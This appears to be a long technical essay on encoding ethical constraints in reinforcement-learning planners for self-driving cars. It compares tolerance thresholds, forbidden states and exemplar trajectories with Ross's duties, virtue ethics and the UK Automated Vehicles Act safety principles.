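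By defining duties, every expert produced a policy that met the requirements, had exactly one violation on average and was as fast as the requirements permitted. Most of the policies produced by editing the reward were either faster but broke the requirements, or met them but drove more slowly than necessary. Editing the reward took 45 minutes on average, compared with 24 for defining the duties.

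The sample road shows why the reward is so hard to adjust. Suppose that a designer drops the tolerance and converts each penalty point into a number of seconds, which the reward then subtracts:

| Seconds per point | Speed in light traffic | Speed in heavy traffic | Average time | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 55 mph | 45 mph | 205.1 s | 2.2 |
| 22 | 45 mph | 45 mph | 240.0 s | 0.6 |
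| 23 | 45 mph | 35 mph | 253.7 s | 0 |

A two-second change takes the car's neglect from more than twice the tolerance to zero. As with the cap on speeding, no conversion rate singles out the plan that uses exactly 1 point.

The study is good evidence that a tolerance is easier to use when someone has already stated the requirement as a tolerance. "At most once per trip on average" translates directly into a penalty of 1 for each violation and a tolerance of 1. If the requirement had been to accept up to 30 seconds of delay for each crowd, editing the reward would have been the easier task. The sample of seven people was also small, the software was the researchers' own, and nobody had to decide which requirements the car should have, which is arguably the difficult part.

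*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem for a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at its base. Under the best policy, the robot flips a fair coin at every step, but no fixed weighting of the rewards for the three places leads it to that policy.

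Calvo-Fullana and colleagues let the weights change while the robot is running. Each weight records how far the robot has fallen behind on one requirement, and the robot switches to a different behaviour when the shortfall becomes large. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the long-run average then meets the requirement with probability 1. On the sample road, this would replace the coin flip with a running tally, so the car would speed when it had points to spare and drive carefully once it had used them up. The engineer would no longer have to explain a crash by pointing to a random number. The new explanation might not satisfy anyone either, since the car would have been speeding because it had driven carefully the week before.

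Evidence from more realistic traffic is mixed. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained simulated cars on 1,300 scenes recorded by Waymo and tested them on 75 others. They combined the average risk to everyone on the road, how unequally it was shared and the worst possible harm into an ethical risk score. They trained one car with a cap on this score and another with the score as a penalty in its reward. The average risk to other road users was 0.398 for a car trained with neither, 0.158 with the penalty, and between 0.071 and 0.099 with the cap, depending on its level.

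The cap only partly explains the successful car's result, because the car also used a training method that replayed rare, dangerous moments more often. Without this method, the capped car scored between 0.134 and 0.165, about the same as the car with the penalty, and tightening the cap no longer reduced the risk. Individual results also varied widely, with standard deviations about as large as the averages. A solver with a complete model of a small city can enforce a cap exactly, but a learning system first has to see enough violations to learn what the cap limits.

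### Why a finite penalty doesn't mean "never"

A tolerance can't guarantee the experts' second requirement, that the car never drive at high speed in heavy traffic. Because it limits only the average penalty per trip, the car can still commit the violation if it does so rarely enough, even when the penalty is very large. With a penalty of $P$ points per violation, a tolerance of $\tau$ permits an average of up to $\tau/P$ violations per trip, which is more than zero for any finite $P$.

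On the sample road with a tolerance of 1, the car never drives through a crowd at 55 mph, because other kinds of neglect save more time per penalty point. At a tolerance of 2.2, it already passes every crowd at 45 mph and speeds on every light-traffic trip, so it can use any further tolerance only to drive through crowds at 55 mph. At a tolerance of 3, it does so in 57 percent of crowds, although the penalty for this is 10.

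Raising that penalty from 10 to 1,000 makes the violation rarer but does not rule it out. With a tolerance of 2.3, the car would still drive at 55 mph through a crowd about once in 10,000 trips. When the penalty is part of a reward, a large enough one can stop the car from doing something whose result is certain, because the car would lose more than it gains, but under a tolerance the car loses nothing by using up the penalty points it is still allowed.

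*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) makes the same distinction for constrained problems in general. A large finite penalty can keep the *average* cost under a cap, but only an infinite penalty makes the system assign zero probability to every trajectory that breaks the limit. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) likewise describes an earlier design that applies an infinite penalty after a violation so that the system complies with probability 1. Its own method uses a bounded penalty, which makes it possible to prove limits on the total violation but not to rule out violations.

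For the car, the simple solution is for the developer to make high speed in heavy traffic a forbidden state and leave the other two violations to the tolerance. The experts had to work with duties alone, and their policies still passed. But Svegliato and colleagues counted violations over only ten simulations of each policy, and a violation that happens once in 10,000 trips would almost certainly not appear in ten.

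### The Ethical Decision Head

Researchers still put ethics into the reward. In August 2026, a group at Stony Brook University published a system that takes over from a car's normal software when braking can no longer prevent a collision. It then chooses between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, train it with a weighted sum:

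$$R_{\text{total}} = 0.3\,R_{\text{base}} + 0.7\,R_{\text{learned}} + \lambda R_{\text{explicit}} .$$

The first term covers basic safety, and the second comes from a model trained on human judgements. The third encodes a moral theory and is off by default ($\lambda=0$), but researchers can switch it on ($\lambda=1$). Its "Kantian" version subtracts 100 points if the car swerves and injures someone. Mbrice and colleagues write that this penalty exceeds any reward the car could earn, so that the policy never deliberately uses a pedestrian as an obstacle.

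This reasoning works for an ideal policy that makes one decision with a known result, but it fails if the result is uncertain. The system limits the learned reward to between −3 and 3, so after weighting, this reward can favour one action over another by up to 4.2 points. If a swerve has a 1 percent chance of injuring someone, the expected penalty is only 1 point, and the learned reward can outweigh it. Training may also fail to produce the best policy.

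The experiments instead examined how the learned term affects the rest of the sum. In the utilitarian version, the correct action was the one with the fewest casualties, which the researchers had worked out for 200 scenarios. With human feedback in the reward, the system chose correctly in only 42.5 percent of the test scenarios, compared with a peak of 90.3 percent without it. With feedback, it never swerved left, although that was correct in half of the 200 scenarios. In about half of the scenarios, it sacrificed the car's occupants or otherwise departed from the utilitarian rule, as human raters had preferred.

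Only two people supplied the feedback, so this shows little about what people in general want from a car. The two accuracy figures may not be comparable, because no whole number of the 40 test scenarios makes 90.3 percent. The result does show how a weighted sum can hide a moral choice. The weights 0.3 and 0.7 determined whose view of the right action prevailed, though they look like training settings, and nobody could have told from them how many people the car would hit. A tolerance on casualties would at least have set a number in advance that others could dispute.

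### Ross's account of duty

Svegliato and his co-authors named this limit after a theory in W. D. Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930). Ross argued that we have several duties, against philosophers who recognised only the duty to produce as much good as possible. He listed keeping promises, repairing wrongs, returning favours, distributing happiness according to merit, helping others, improving oneself and not injuring anyone. Each is a *prima facie duty*, a feature of an act that would make it one's duty if no other morally significant feature counted against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) calls this notion the most innovative element of his theory.

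Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. On Ross's view, both the promise and the accident count, but preventing the accident is the stronger duty in that situation. The model in the simulated city partly follows this view, since it has more than one duty and none of them is absolute. It also sets the higher penalty for neglecting careful operation, much as Ross thought the duty not to injure others was more stringent than the duty to help them.

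The tolerance is harder to find in Ross, who allowed a person to set a duty aside when another duty was weightier. No other duty requires the car to speed on a quarter of its light-traffic trips. It speeds to arrive 43.6 seconds earlier, and because its average stays within the tolerance. Tesla made a similar allowance when it let some of its cars roll through stop signs. Ross could count the passenger's time as a reason if the passenger were on the way to help someone or had promised to arrive by noon. But the car's states don't include the purpose of the trip, and every second has the same value in its reward.

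A developer could add such duties, and they would conflict with careful driving in roughly the way Ross had in mind. But the penalties would still settle each conflict before the trip began. Ross thought no one could lay down general rules for comparing duties, beyond noting that some, such as keeping promises, are especially stringent. For the rest he quoted Aristotle: "The decision rests with perception." One studies the situation as fully as possible and forms an opinion, which may be wrong.

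He also thought that if keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else, one should keep it, and that only a much larger difference could justify breaking it. The linear program has no such margin, so it moves all the neglect from crowds to empty roads when a penalty passes 3.14, even though the two plans take the same time at that point.

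Other designs in machine ethics come closer to this part of Ross's theory. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) settles conflicts between moral obligations by ranking the reasons behind them rather than through the reward, and some pairs of reasons may have no ranking. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit represent moral reasons with different weights and have the system learn from cases that come with a verdict. This resembles Ross's view that people recognise what is right in particular acts before they arrive at general principles. However, the system still ends up with weights, which Ross didn't think anyone could write down.

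Ross also held that a duty keeps some of its force after a person has rightly set it aside. Someone who breaks a promise to a friend in order to prevent an accident should feel compunction and make it up to the friend. In the simulated city, a neglected duty is only counted in a total that resets to zero for the next trip. The running account of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues would at least make the car drive more carefully after a period of neglect. But Ross thought reparation was owed to the person wronged, and the extra care would benefit whoever was on the road next.

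## Permitted trajectories in the simulated city

Exemplar trajectories describe good driving, whereas forbidden states and penalties describe bad driving. The car may do only what the exemplar trajectories show. The developer supplies a set $M$ of trajectories, each written as a sequence $\langle s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots,s_\ell\rangle$ of states and actions. Svegliato and colleagues link the idea to learning by demonstration, in which a robot learns a task from a skilled person's performance.

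The *alignment test* decides whether the car may take action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\alpha(s,a)=\exists\,m\in M,\ i:\ \bigl(s=m(s_i)\ \wedge\ a=m(a_i)\bigr).$$

At some step $i$ of some trajectory $m$, the model driver must have been in exactly that state and taken exactly that action. A policy passes if the action it picks in every state passes. The linear program needs one condition for each pair of state and action:

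$$\mu(s,a)\le[\alpha(s,a)].$$

The bracket equals 1 if the pair passes the test and 0 if it fails. A failing pair gets zero visits, so this rule deletes actions, as a list of forbidden states does.

Taken literally, the condition is too strict for pairs that pass, because it caps their discounted visits at 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, a car that reaches its destination after nine actions and stays there accumulates about 12.6 discounted visits. The cars in the experiment reach their destinations, so the software presumably uses a looser cap. Replacing the 1 with $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible total, would fix this.

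As with forbidden states, the definition covers every state in the model, while the linear form covers only those that the car may visit. The difference matters here because drivers who avoid highways demonstrate nothing on a highway, so no policy could satisfy the definition from their trajectories alone. The linear form only keeps the car out of states where it would have nothing to copy, which is surely what the developer wants.

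### Joining pieces of different trajectories

The test covers one state and one action at a time, so the car may switch from one model driver's trajectory to another's. If one trajectory runs from Home to the train station and another from the train station to the Office, the car can make the whole trip even though nobody demonstrated it.

The car can also drive in a way that no model driver did. Suppose a trip consists of two roads like the sample road, both with light pedestrian traffic. One driver is running late and takes the first road at 55 mph and the second at 45. Another does the reverse. Each speeds on one road and needs about 436 seconds. The car copies the faster half of each trip, so it speeds on both roads and arrives in 393 seconds.

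The model also loses the order of events, even within a single trajectory. Suppose a driver arrives at the School as the children are leaving, waits two minutes, and then turns onto the next road. Her trajectory contains two actions at the School, staying and turning. The model uses the same state for the School before and after the wait, so the car may turn at once. The solver will always skip the wait because it adds 120 seconds. A developer could add "has already waited" to the state, much like the timer for crowds, but would have to know in advance which parts of the past matter. Rulebooks avoid this problem by comparing whole trajectories.

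The alignment test also doesn't count how often a model driver did something. If one recorded trip in a hundred includes driving past a crowd at 55 mph, a set of 100 trips has a 63 percent chance of containing that lapse, and a set of 500 trips has a 99 percent chance. Once the lapse is in the set, the car is permitted to repeat it every day. Collecting more recordings of real drivers therefore makes the limit looser, and a solver that minimises travel time will find the worst moment in the collection. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also proposes that machines learn from imperfect exemplars, but to acquire stable patterns of behaviour. A single lapse, which is enough to permit the behaviour under the alignment test, would presumably have little effect on such a pattern.

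### Cautious and proactive trajectories

The study used two kinds of trajectory. *Cautious* trajectories show driving at normal speed in light pedestrian traffic and at low speed in heavy traffic. *Proactive* trajectories show a driver avoiding all highways and two places with many students, the School and the College. The prices of morality were:

| Trajectories | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
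| Cautious | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Cautious and proactive | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

The cautious limit lengthens trips by as much as forbidding both sets of states, since either limit allows the car the same speeds. The effect of avoiding places depends much more on the map. Avoiding them adds only 2.36 percentage points on the third task, but on the second it makes the trip take roughly twice as long as with no limit.

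On the trip from Home to the Office, the car with both kinds of trajectory takes five roads instead of three. It turns off at the train station onto Merrick Road, then follows Pleasant Street, State Street and Oak Road, avoiding Sunrise Highway. Svegliato and colleagues show four plans for this trip, and this is the only one in which a moral limit changes the route.

In the model, the detour takes the car through more crowds on average. One road in five has heavy traffic, so the five-road detour meets an average of one crowd per trip, while the three-road route meets 0.6. The reason to avoid a campus is that students are there, but the model's traffic probabilities don't account for them. The rule also applies at midnight and on Sundays, because the states don't include the time.

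### Why did the price rise?

An action passes the alignment test if at least one trajectory in the set contains it, so adding trajectories can permit more actions but cannot rule any out. Every policy that passed before still passes, so the best permitted policy cannot get slower. The figures in the second row should therefore be no higher than those in the first.

On the sample road, no additional driver can make the trip longer. With cautious trajectories, the car drives at 45 mph in light traffic and 35 mph in heavy traffic, and takes 253.7 seconds on average. Adding a driver who always goes at 35 mph changes nothing, because copying her in light traffic would only slow the car down. Adding one who always goes at 45 mph lowers the average to 240 seconds, because the car copies him in heavy traffic.

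Yet Svegliato and colleagues define the larger set as the union of the cautious and proactive trajectories, and report that the price "increases with more moral trajectories". A union of permitted trajectories loosens the limit, but the paper treats it like a union of forbidden states, which tightens the limit.

The experiment most plausibly required both qualities, so the car could copy only driving that was cautious and also avoided the highways and campuses. The published route fits this reading, since the car stays off the highway and keeps to low and normal speeds. Under a true union, either quality would have been enough, and the car could have taken the shorter route over Sunrise Highway at cautious speeds.

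No correction settles the question. The official page for the paper carried none as of June 2026, and the published example for the *morality* library uses a list of forbidden squares rather than trajectories. The best evidence comes from another group. Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2023), in *Processus de décision markoviens éthiques*, rebuilt the same city with a model of their own. They entered the cautious driving as a good trajectory for the car to follow. But they turned the proactive set into a *bad* trajectory for the car to avoid, made up of every step that reaches a highway or a school. Their prices were:

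| Trajectories | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow cautious driving | 36.12% | 36.98% | 43.59% |
| Avoid highways and schools | 11.54% | 52.22% | 0% |
| Both | 64.38% | 127.73% | 50.28% |

The sizes of the losses aren't comparable with those from 2021, because they depend on how each group built the reward for the trip. But the loss again rises when the car has to satisfy both sets. Treating the proactive set as a prohibition therefore reproduces the 2021 trend, though the original code may have worked differently.

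Together, the two requirements also add more than the sum of what each adds alone. On the third task, avoiding highways and schools adds nothing by itself, but it adds 6.69 percentage points when the car must also drive cautiously. This is probably because driving slower adds proportionally less time on a highway than on other roads, so a cautious car loses more than a fast one when it can't use the highway.

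The discrepancy matters beyond one table because a set of permitted trajectories cannot express avoidance. If one driver stays off the highway and another takes it, the set still permits highway driving. To enforce the avoidance, the developer has to exclude every trajectory that uses a highway, or apply two alignment tests and require each action to pass both. The same choice arises when groups that supply model drivers disagree. If the developer pools their trajectories, the car may follow the most permissive group in every state. If the car must pass each group's test separately, it may do only what all of them have demonstrated, which could be nothing.

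### Traffic that nobody demonstrated

Now suppose the sample road has three levels of pedestrian traffic: light with probability 0.7, moderate with probability 0.1 and heavy with probability 0.2. The cautious drivers have demonstrated driving only in light and heavy traffic. No action passes the test in moderate traffic, so the constraint is unrealizable, and it would be unrealizable even if moderate traffic occurred once in a million trips.

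This is an odd result, because 35 mph was slow enough for a heavy crowd and must be slow enough for a smaller one. Virtue ethics is based on what a virtuous person does in similar situations, but the test requires an identical one. The developer could tell the car to copy the nearest demonstrated state, but must then decide whether moderate traffic is nearer to light or to heavy. The car drives at 45 mph if it counts as light, and the average trip takes 253.7 seconds; if it counts as heavy, the car slows to 35 mph and the average is 260.6 seconds. The trajectories don't show which state is nearer, so the developer has to make the moral judgement that the model drivers were meant to supply.

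A more detailed description of the world makes such gaps more common. If moderate traffic occurs on one trip in a hundred, there is a 37 percent chance that it occurs on none of 100 recorded trips. A less detailed description has fewer gaps but merges situations that a good driver would tell apart. A driver may slow to 35 mph for a crowd of children and pass a crowd of adults at 45. If the model classifies both crowds as "heavy traffic", the car may pass either one at 45.

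Stojanovski and colleagues fill the gaps in the opposite way. Their model ranks minimising harm first, maximising good second and travel time third. Actions in states that no good trajectory covers count as neither good nor harmful. Their car would therefore never be stuck in moderate traffic, but it could drive at 55 mph there. The two sets of forbidden states would give a result in between, allowing 45 mph in moderate traffic but not 55.

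Their model also separates two ways of leaving a good trajectory. If the car picks the same action as the model driver but ends up somewhere else, it has prevented some good without causing harm. If it picks a different action, it has also caused harm. Stojanovski and colleagues argue that virtue ethics needs this distinction because the intention behind an act matters more in virtue ethics than the result.

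Svegliato's alignment test does not consider results, which could help when light traffic may turn heavy partway along the road. A careful driver picks 45 mph in light traffic despite the small chance of a crowd, so the car may do the same, whereas a list of forbidden states would rule it out. But the car needs a demonstration to copy if the crowd does appear. If no model driver has shown how to brake in that situation, the linear program keeps the car out of it by deleting 45 mph in light traffic, and since nobody demonstrated 35 mph there, the trip becomes impossible. Recordings of good drivers are likely to contain few examples of recovering from trouble, because good drivers seldom get into it.

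### Is copying a virtuous driver a form of virtue?

The 2021 paper's account of virtue ethics cites Rosalind Hursthouse's *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), among other work. Hursthouse held that an action is right if it is what a virtuous agent would characteristically do in the circumstances. The word "characteristically", which the alignment test lacks, matters because even a considerate driver may speed past a school on a bad day, and that doesn't make speeding right.

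Hursthouse also followed Aristotle in thinking that virtue requires *practical wisdom*, the ability to see what matters in a situation and reason well about what to do. A driver with practical wisdom slows down for a crowd because someone may step into the road. She would also slow down for three children with a ball, although the model would classify that as light traffic. Her trajectory records her speed but not her reason for slowing down, from which the car could have worked out how to behave in moderate traffic.

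The car caught at 45 mph in a crowd resembles a known problem case for Hursthouse's definition. She considered a man who has persuaded two women to bear his child by promising to marry each of them. A virtuous man would not be in that position, so asking what a virtuous man would do there gives no guidance, but the man who is in it still has to act.

Another objection is that the definition is circular. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) warns against defining virtues as the traits of virtuous exemplars, because someone must first know which people are virtuous. It favours starting from *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's idea of a flourishing life, and describing virtues by the goals or moral goods that an agent tries to bring about. The paper on the simulated city avoids the problem because it describes the trajectories by the behaviour they are supposed to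 show, and it doesn't report recording any driver. "Normal speed in light traffic, low speed in heavy" is a rule, which the exemplars only illustrate.

The car in the simulated city doesn't learn anything. It looks up which actions are in the permitted set and takes the fastest plan that uses only those actions. This leaves unused the main attraction of exemplars, which is that a machine learning from them might pick up what its developers cannot state. People can often recognise good driving without being able to write down what makes it good. *The Virtuous Machine* (Berberich and Diepold, 2018) even proposes that imitating moral exemplars can solve the value alignment problem, the problem of making a machine pursue what people value. It argues that Aristotle's ethics suits modern AI because both emphasise learning from experience.

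*Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (2018) describes a richer role for exemplary people in older traditions, where they help the learner develop. Confucian ethics has the *junzi*, Aristotle has the *phronimoi*, and Buddhists on the path to enlightenment receive direction from a community of such people. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* sets a similar standard for machines, which should have dispositions that stay stable when incentives and circumstances change. The car would fail a simple version of that test, because if one reckless trajectory were added to the set, it would drive recklessly wherever that saved time. The alignment test is better understood as a list of permitted actions. Such a list can be a sensible safeguard, but calling the car cautious credits it with a trait that belongs to whoever chose the trajectories.

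### The careful and competent driver in British law

British law also uses a model driver, but an imagined one. According to the government's research page *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, "careful and competent" is the existing legal benchmark for human drivers. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies it to machines. Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles* explains that section 2 requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that road safety in Great Britain is better with these vehicles than without them.

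A regulator can ask what an imagined careful and competent driver would do in moderate traffic, even if nobody has recorded such driving. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, the law firm Stewarts' reply to the government, Lucie Clinch and Julian Chamberlayne point out that this standard is higher than that of an average driver, who may be tired or distracted. However, someone has to judge what the imagined driver would do, and no solver can take that judgement as a constraint in a linear program.

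The Act also compares levels of safety rather than individual actions, so a car may drive unlike any person as long as it is as safe as a careful human driver. The alignment test instead copies a person's speed without checking whether the car can see a child between parked cars as early as that person would, so an action that is safe for the model driver may not be safe for the car.

The government published the draft Statement, which contains ten principles, on 17 June 2026. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* describes them as based on the behaviours of careful and competent drivers, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions. Two of the principles, as summarised in National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles*, apply directly to undemonstrated situations.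 The first is that a vehicle should drive itself only within the limits for which its makers designed it, and should have a strategy ready if it may exceed them. The second is that any data developers use from human drivers should come from comparable places and circumstances and sufficiently represent Great Britain. A developer who trained a car on recordings from wide American roads would have trouble meeting the second requirement for narrow village streets.

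The wording is loose in places, and respondents wanted different things. Clinch and Chamberlayne objected that asking vehicles to "be considerate around" pedestrians and other vulnerable people sounds weaker than the careful and competent standard itself. The technology trade association techUK welcomed the use of behaviours instead of numerical targets, but wanted further guidance and flexible application, with behaviour judged in context (summarised in techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*).

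The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. In October, according to techUK, the Department for Transport still had to analyse the responses, and the final text needs Parliament's approval before it takes effect. The government aims to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road* reports that the government's pilot scheme already requires a driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. Passengers in London have been able to book self-driving taxis since 3 September 2026, but Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) notes that each taxi still has a licensed safety driver at the wheel.

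## What each kind of limit can and cannot express

Mathematically, the three limits are two kinds of rule. Forbidden states and exemplar trajectories both produce a list of the actions the car may take in each state. A tolerance above zero sets a cap on a total, and no such list can express that cap.

### Turning a tolerance into a ban

Suppose a developer sets the tolerance to zero and gives a penalty of 1 point to each state in the forbidden set $F$ and to no other state. The tolerance condition becomes

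$$\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\sum_{f\in F}T(s,a,f)\le 0 .$$

No term in this sum can be negative, so the total is zero only if every term is zero. If an action has any chance of leading to a forbidden state, its occupancy $\mu(s,a)$ must therefore be zero. This is the forbidden-state rule. Any positive penalty, whether 1 point or 1,000, has the same effect.

The conversion works only if no other state has a penalty. The car in the simulated city also incurs a penalty for driving slowly in light traffic. That penalty is harmless if traffic never changes, because the car can drive at normal speed in light traffic without a penalty. But if light traffic on the sample road may turn heavy, a ban still allows 35 mph, while a zero tolerance that also covers slow driving is unrealizable, because the car would certainly incur a penalty at 35 mph and might incur one at 45.

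### Lists of allowed actions

Under the forbidden-state rule, the actions allowed in state $s$ are those that cannot lead to a forbidden state. Under the alignment test, they are those that some model driver took there:

$$A_F(s)=\{a: T(s,a,f)=0 \text{ for every } f\in F\},\qquad A_M(s)=\{a:\alpha(s,a)=1\}.$$

Either way, a policy complies if it picks only listed actions in every state that the car may visit. Skalse and Abate show that a set of policies is the complete set of optimal policies for some reward if and only if it is defined by such a list, with at least one action listed for every state. A reward can therefore express either limit when that limit is the only aim. If the car should also arrive quickly, the reward still needs a large enough penalty for breaking the limit.

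Exemplar trajectories can produce any list of permitted actions, because the developer can supply a one-step trajectory for each one, but forbidden states can't, because they rule out actions only by where they may lead. In the simulated city, driving to the School and waiting at the School both lead to the same state, being at the School, so forbidding states can't prevent the car from waiting there while still letting it pass through. A developer who wants this can instead supply trajectories in which the driver always turns onto the next road at once.

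### Why two of the limits have the same price

If both sets of states are forbidden, the car may drive at low or normal speed in light traffic and at low speed in heavy traffic. Cautious trajectories allow the same combinations except low speed in light traffic, which a car programmed to minimize travel time would not choose anyway. On a highway, for example, driving at 75 instead of 65 mph takes 2 more seconds of acceleration but saves 7.4 seconds per mile, so it saves time overall on any highway longer than about 0.27 miles.

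Removing an option that the best policy never uses doesn't change the best policy. Svegliato and colleagues therefore report the same price of morality for both limits on each of their three tasks. Stojanovski and colleagues also found the two prices equal in their version of the city.

They also tested a ban on the inconsiderate states alone, which they describe as normal or high speed in heavy traffic, and separately a duty to drive at low speed in heavy traffic. As described, both rules allow only low speed in heavy traffic, so their prices should match. But the duty has prices of 15.47, 15.98 and 22.46 percent, while the ban has a price of zero on every task. The zeros fit the 2021 definition, which counts only *normal* speed in heavy traffic as inconsiderate. Under that ban alone, a car can pass every crowd at 10 mph over the limit, as it would have done without the ban.

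Two limits can also reduce the car's performance by the same amount without being equivalent. If light traffic may turn heavy, for example, the set of forbidden states makes the car slow to 35 mph in light traffic, which no cautious driver has demonstrated.

### Why a positive tolerance is different

Suppose a trip covers two roads, both with light pedestrian traffic. Speeding on each road incurs 2 points, and the tolerance is 2. The car may speed on either road but not both, since that would total 4 points.

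No list of allowed actions can express a rule that lets a vehicle speed on either of two roads but not on both. To permit speeding on either one, the list must allow 55 mph on each road, and it then also permits speeding on both.

Researchers have used the same argument to show what rewards cannot express. Skalse and Abate give the task "always go in the same direction". Always going left and always going right are both acceptable, but a mixture of the two is not. Abel, Dabney and colleagues had already proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that a reward based only on the current step cannot capture some sets of acceptable behaviours. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses one of their examples, in which a policy is acceptable only if it takes different actions in two states.

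A tolerance threshold can also lead to random driving, for a geometric reason. The occupancy measures of all policies form a many-sided solid, and each corner corresponds to a policy that never randomises. A list of forbidden states sets some occupancies to zero, which restricts the solver to one face of the solid, whose corners are also corners of the whole. A tolerance threshold cuts through the solid and creates new corners along the cut, each a mixture of two old ones. A linear program always has a best solution at a corner, and after the cut that corner may be one of these mixtures, which can require the car to choose between actions at random.

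### What an average leaves open on a single trip

*Markov's inequality* shows how often a single trip can go well over the tolerance. If $X$ is the total penalty on a trip and is never negative, then for any positive number $a$

$$\Pr(X\ge a)\le \frac{E[X]}{a}.$$

Penalties of $a$ or more can occur on at most a fraction $E[X]/a$ of trips, because otherwise those trips alone would push the average above $E[X]$. With a tolerance of 1, the car can therefore incur 10 points or more on at most one trip in ten. On the sample road, a car that passes half of all crowds at 55 mph and neglects nothing else reaches this limit, incurring 10 points on a tenth of its trips, and still complies.

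The fastest plan for a tolerance of 1 is milder, but it still exceeds the tolerance on two trips in five. It incurs 3 points on a fifth of trips, 2 points on another fifth and none on the rest. The 2021 user study's requirement of at most one violation per trip on average would likewise permit three violations on up to a third of trips.

A limit on average neglect suits a fleet operator or a regulator, because over thousands of trips the total neglect will be close to the average times the number of trips. It gives less protection to a pedestrian who meets the car on a trip with above-average neglect.

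The developer can cap the penalty on every trip by adding a running total of penalty points to the state and forbidding all states in which the total exceeds the cap. With a cap of 2 points, the car on the sample road drives at 55 mph in light traffic and 35 mph in heavy traffic, and it slows for every crowd. Its trips take 218.8 seconds on average, compared with 231.3 seconds when the average penalty is limited to 1 point. Its average penalty is higher, at 1.6 points.

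Under a cap on every trip, as under any other ban, even a tiny risk can abruptly change what the agent may do. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* proposes an intermediate limit, under which the agent follows only sequences of actions that keep the probability of a violation sufficiently low. The agent must then be able to estimate that probability for each sequence. A tolerance can give a similar guarantee only if it is very strict. To ensure that at most 1 percent of trips incur 10 points, the tolerance would have to be 0.1, which would also rule out most minor neglect.

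### Requirements that escape all three

None of the three limits can depend on the past unless the state records it. For example, the state must record that a car passed a crowd too fast for a limit to require the car to stay below the speed limit on the next road. Recording more of the past makes the model larger. Recording which of five roads were crowded takes 32 versions of each state, while recording only how many were crowded takes six.

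Other formal languages can describe sequences of events directly. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective, including linear temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", and reward machines, which change the reward as events unfold. Each of these two can express tasks that the other cannot, and the team argues that no formalism is both the most expressive and easy to optimise. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) write the moral constraint in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Their method reaches a local maximum, so a better permitted policy may exist, whereas a linear program finds the best one.

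The three limits also can't rank one violation above any number of lesser ones. A tolerance can set a higher penalty for a worse violation, but enough lesser violations still add up to the same penalty. In the sample road example, speeding on five empty roads counts the same as driving through one crowd at 55 mph. Rulebooks express such rankings directly.

When no policy complies, the solver has no answer under any of the three limits. The limits also don't specify what a car should do after it breaks a rule partway through a trip. Logicians call the missing instruction a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, a duty that applies once another duty has failed. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of a medicine cabinet that ought to be full. If it isn't, the agent ought to order more medicine. For a car going 45 mph in a crowd, the obvious contrary-to-duty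 obligation is to slow down.

A breach may also be justified. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes a parent speeding to the hospital with a dying child as a case where there is no reason for punishment. For other cases, it suggests penalties that depend on how much of the set of norms the agent violates. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) instead distinguishes states from which corrective actions can restore acceptable behaviour from states where they cannot. For example, a car going too fast in a crowd can still brake, but it cannot undo hitting someone.

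### Joining several limits

When a developer combines several limits, each adds its own lines to the linear program, which remains linear. This is useful when a requirement includes both an average and a ban. On the sample road with a tolerance of 3, also forbidding high speed in heavy traffic adds only 5 seconds to the average trip.

A limit that has no effect alone may matter in combination with another. In the results of Stojanovski and colleagues, a ban on inconsiderate states caused no performance loss by itself, but adding it to a ban on hazardous states raised the loss from 25.82 to 36.12 percent on the first task. The ban on normal speed in crowds slows the car only when the car can't drive at high speed.

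Svegliato and colleagues suggest that joining limits might resolve conflicts between stakeholders, but joining them gives each group a veto. If residents forbid speeds above 35 mph in heavy traffic and a delivery company forbids speeds below 45 mph, the car has no permitted speed. If satisfying either group would be enough, the developer can solve the problem once for each group's limit and keep the faster plan.

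### Planning when no option is blameless

Stojanovski and colleagues always get a policy because they rank policies instead of accepting or rejecting them. In their *ethical MDP*, each transition between states can promote a moral value, betray it or not affect it. Promoting a negative value causes harm, and betraying one prevents harm. Before it considers good or travel time, the solver minimises

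$$\text{harm caused}-\text{harm prevented}+\epsilon\times\text{harm prevented},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The last term in the formula makes repairing a harm worse than never causing it. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and later steps count in full, causing one harm and then repairing it scores 0.1, while causing none scores 0.

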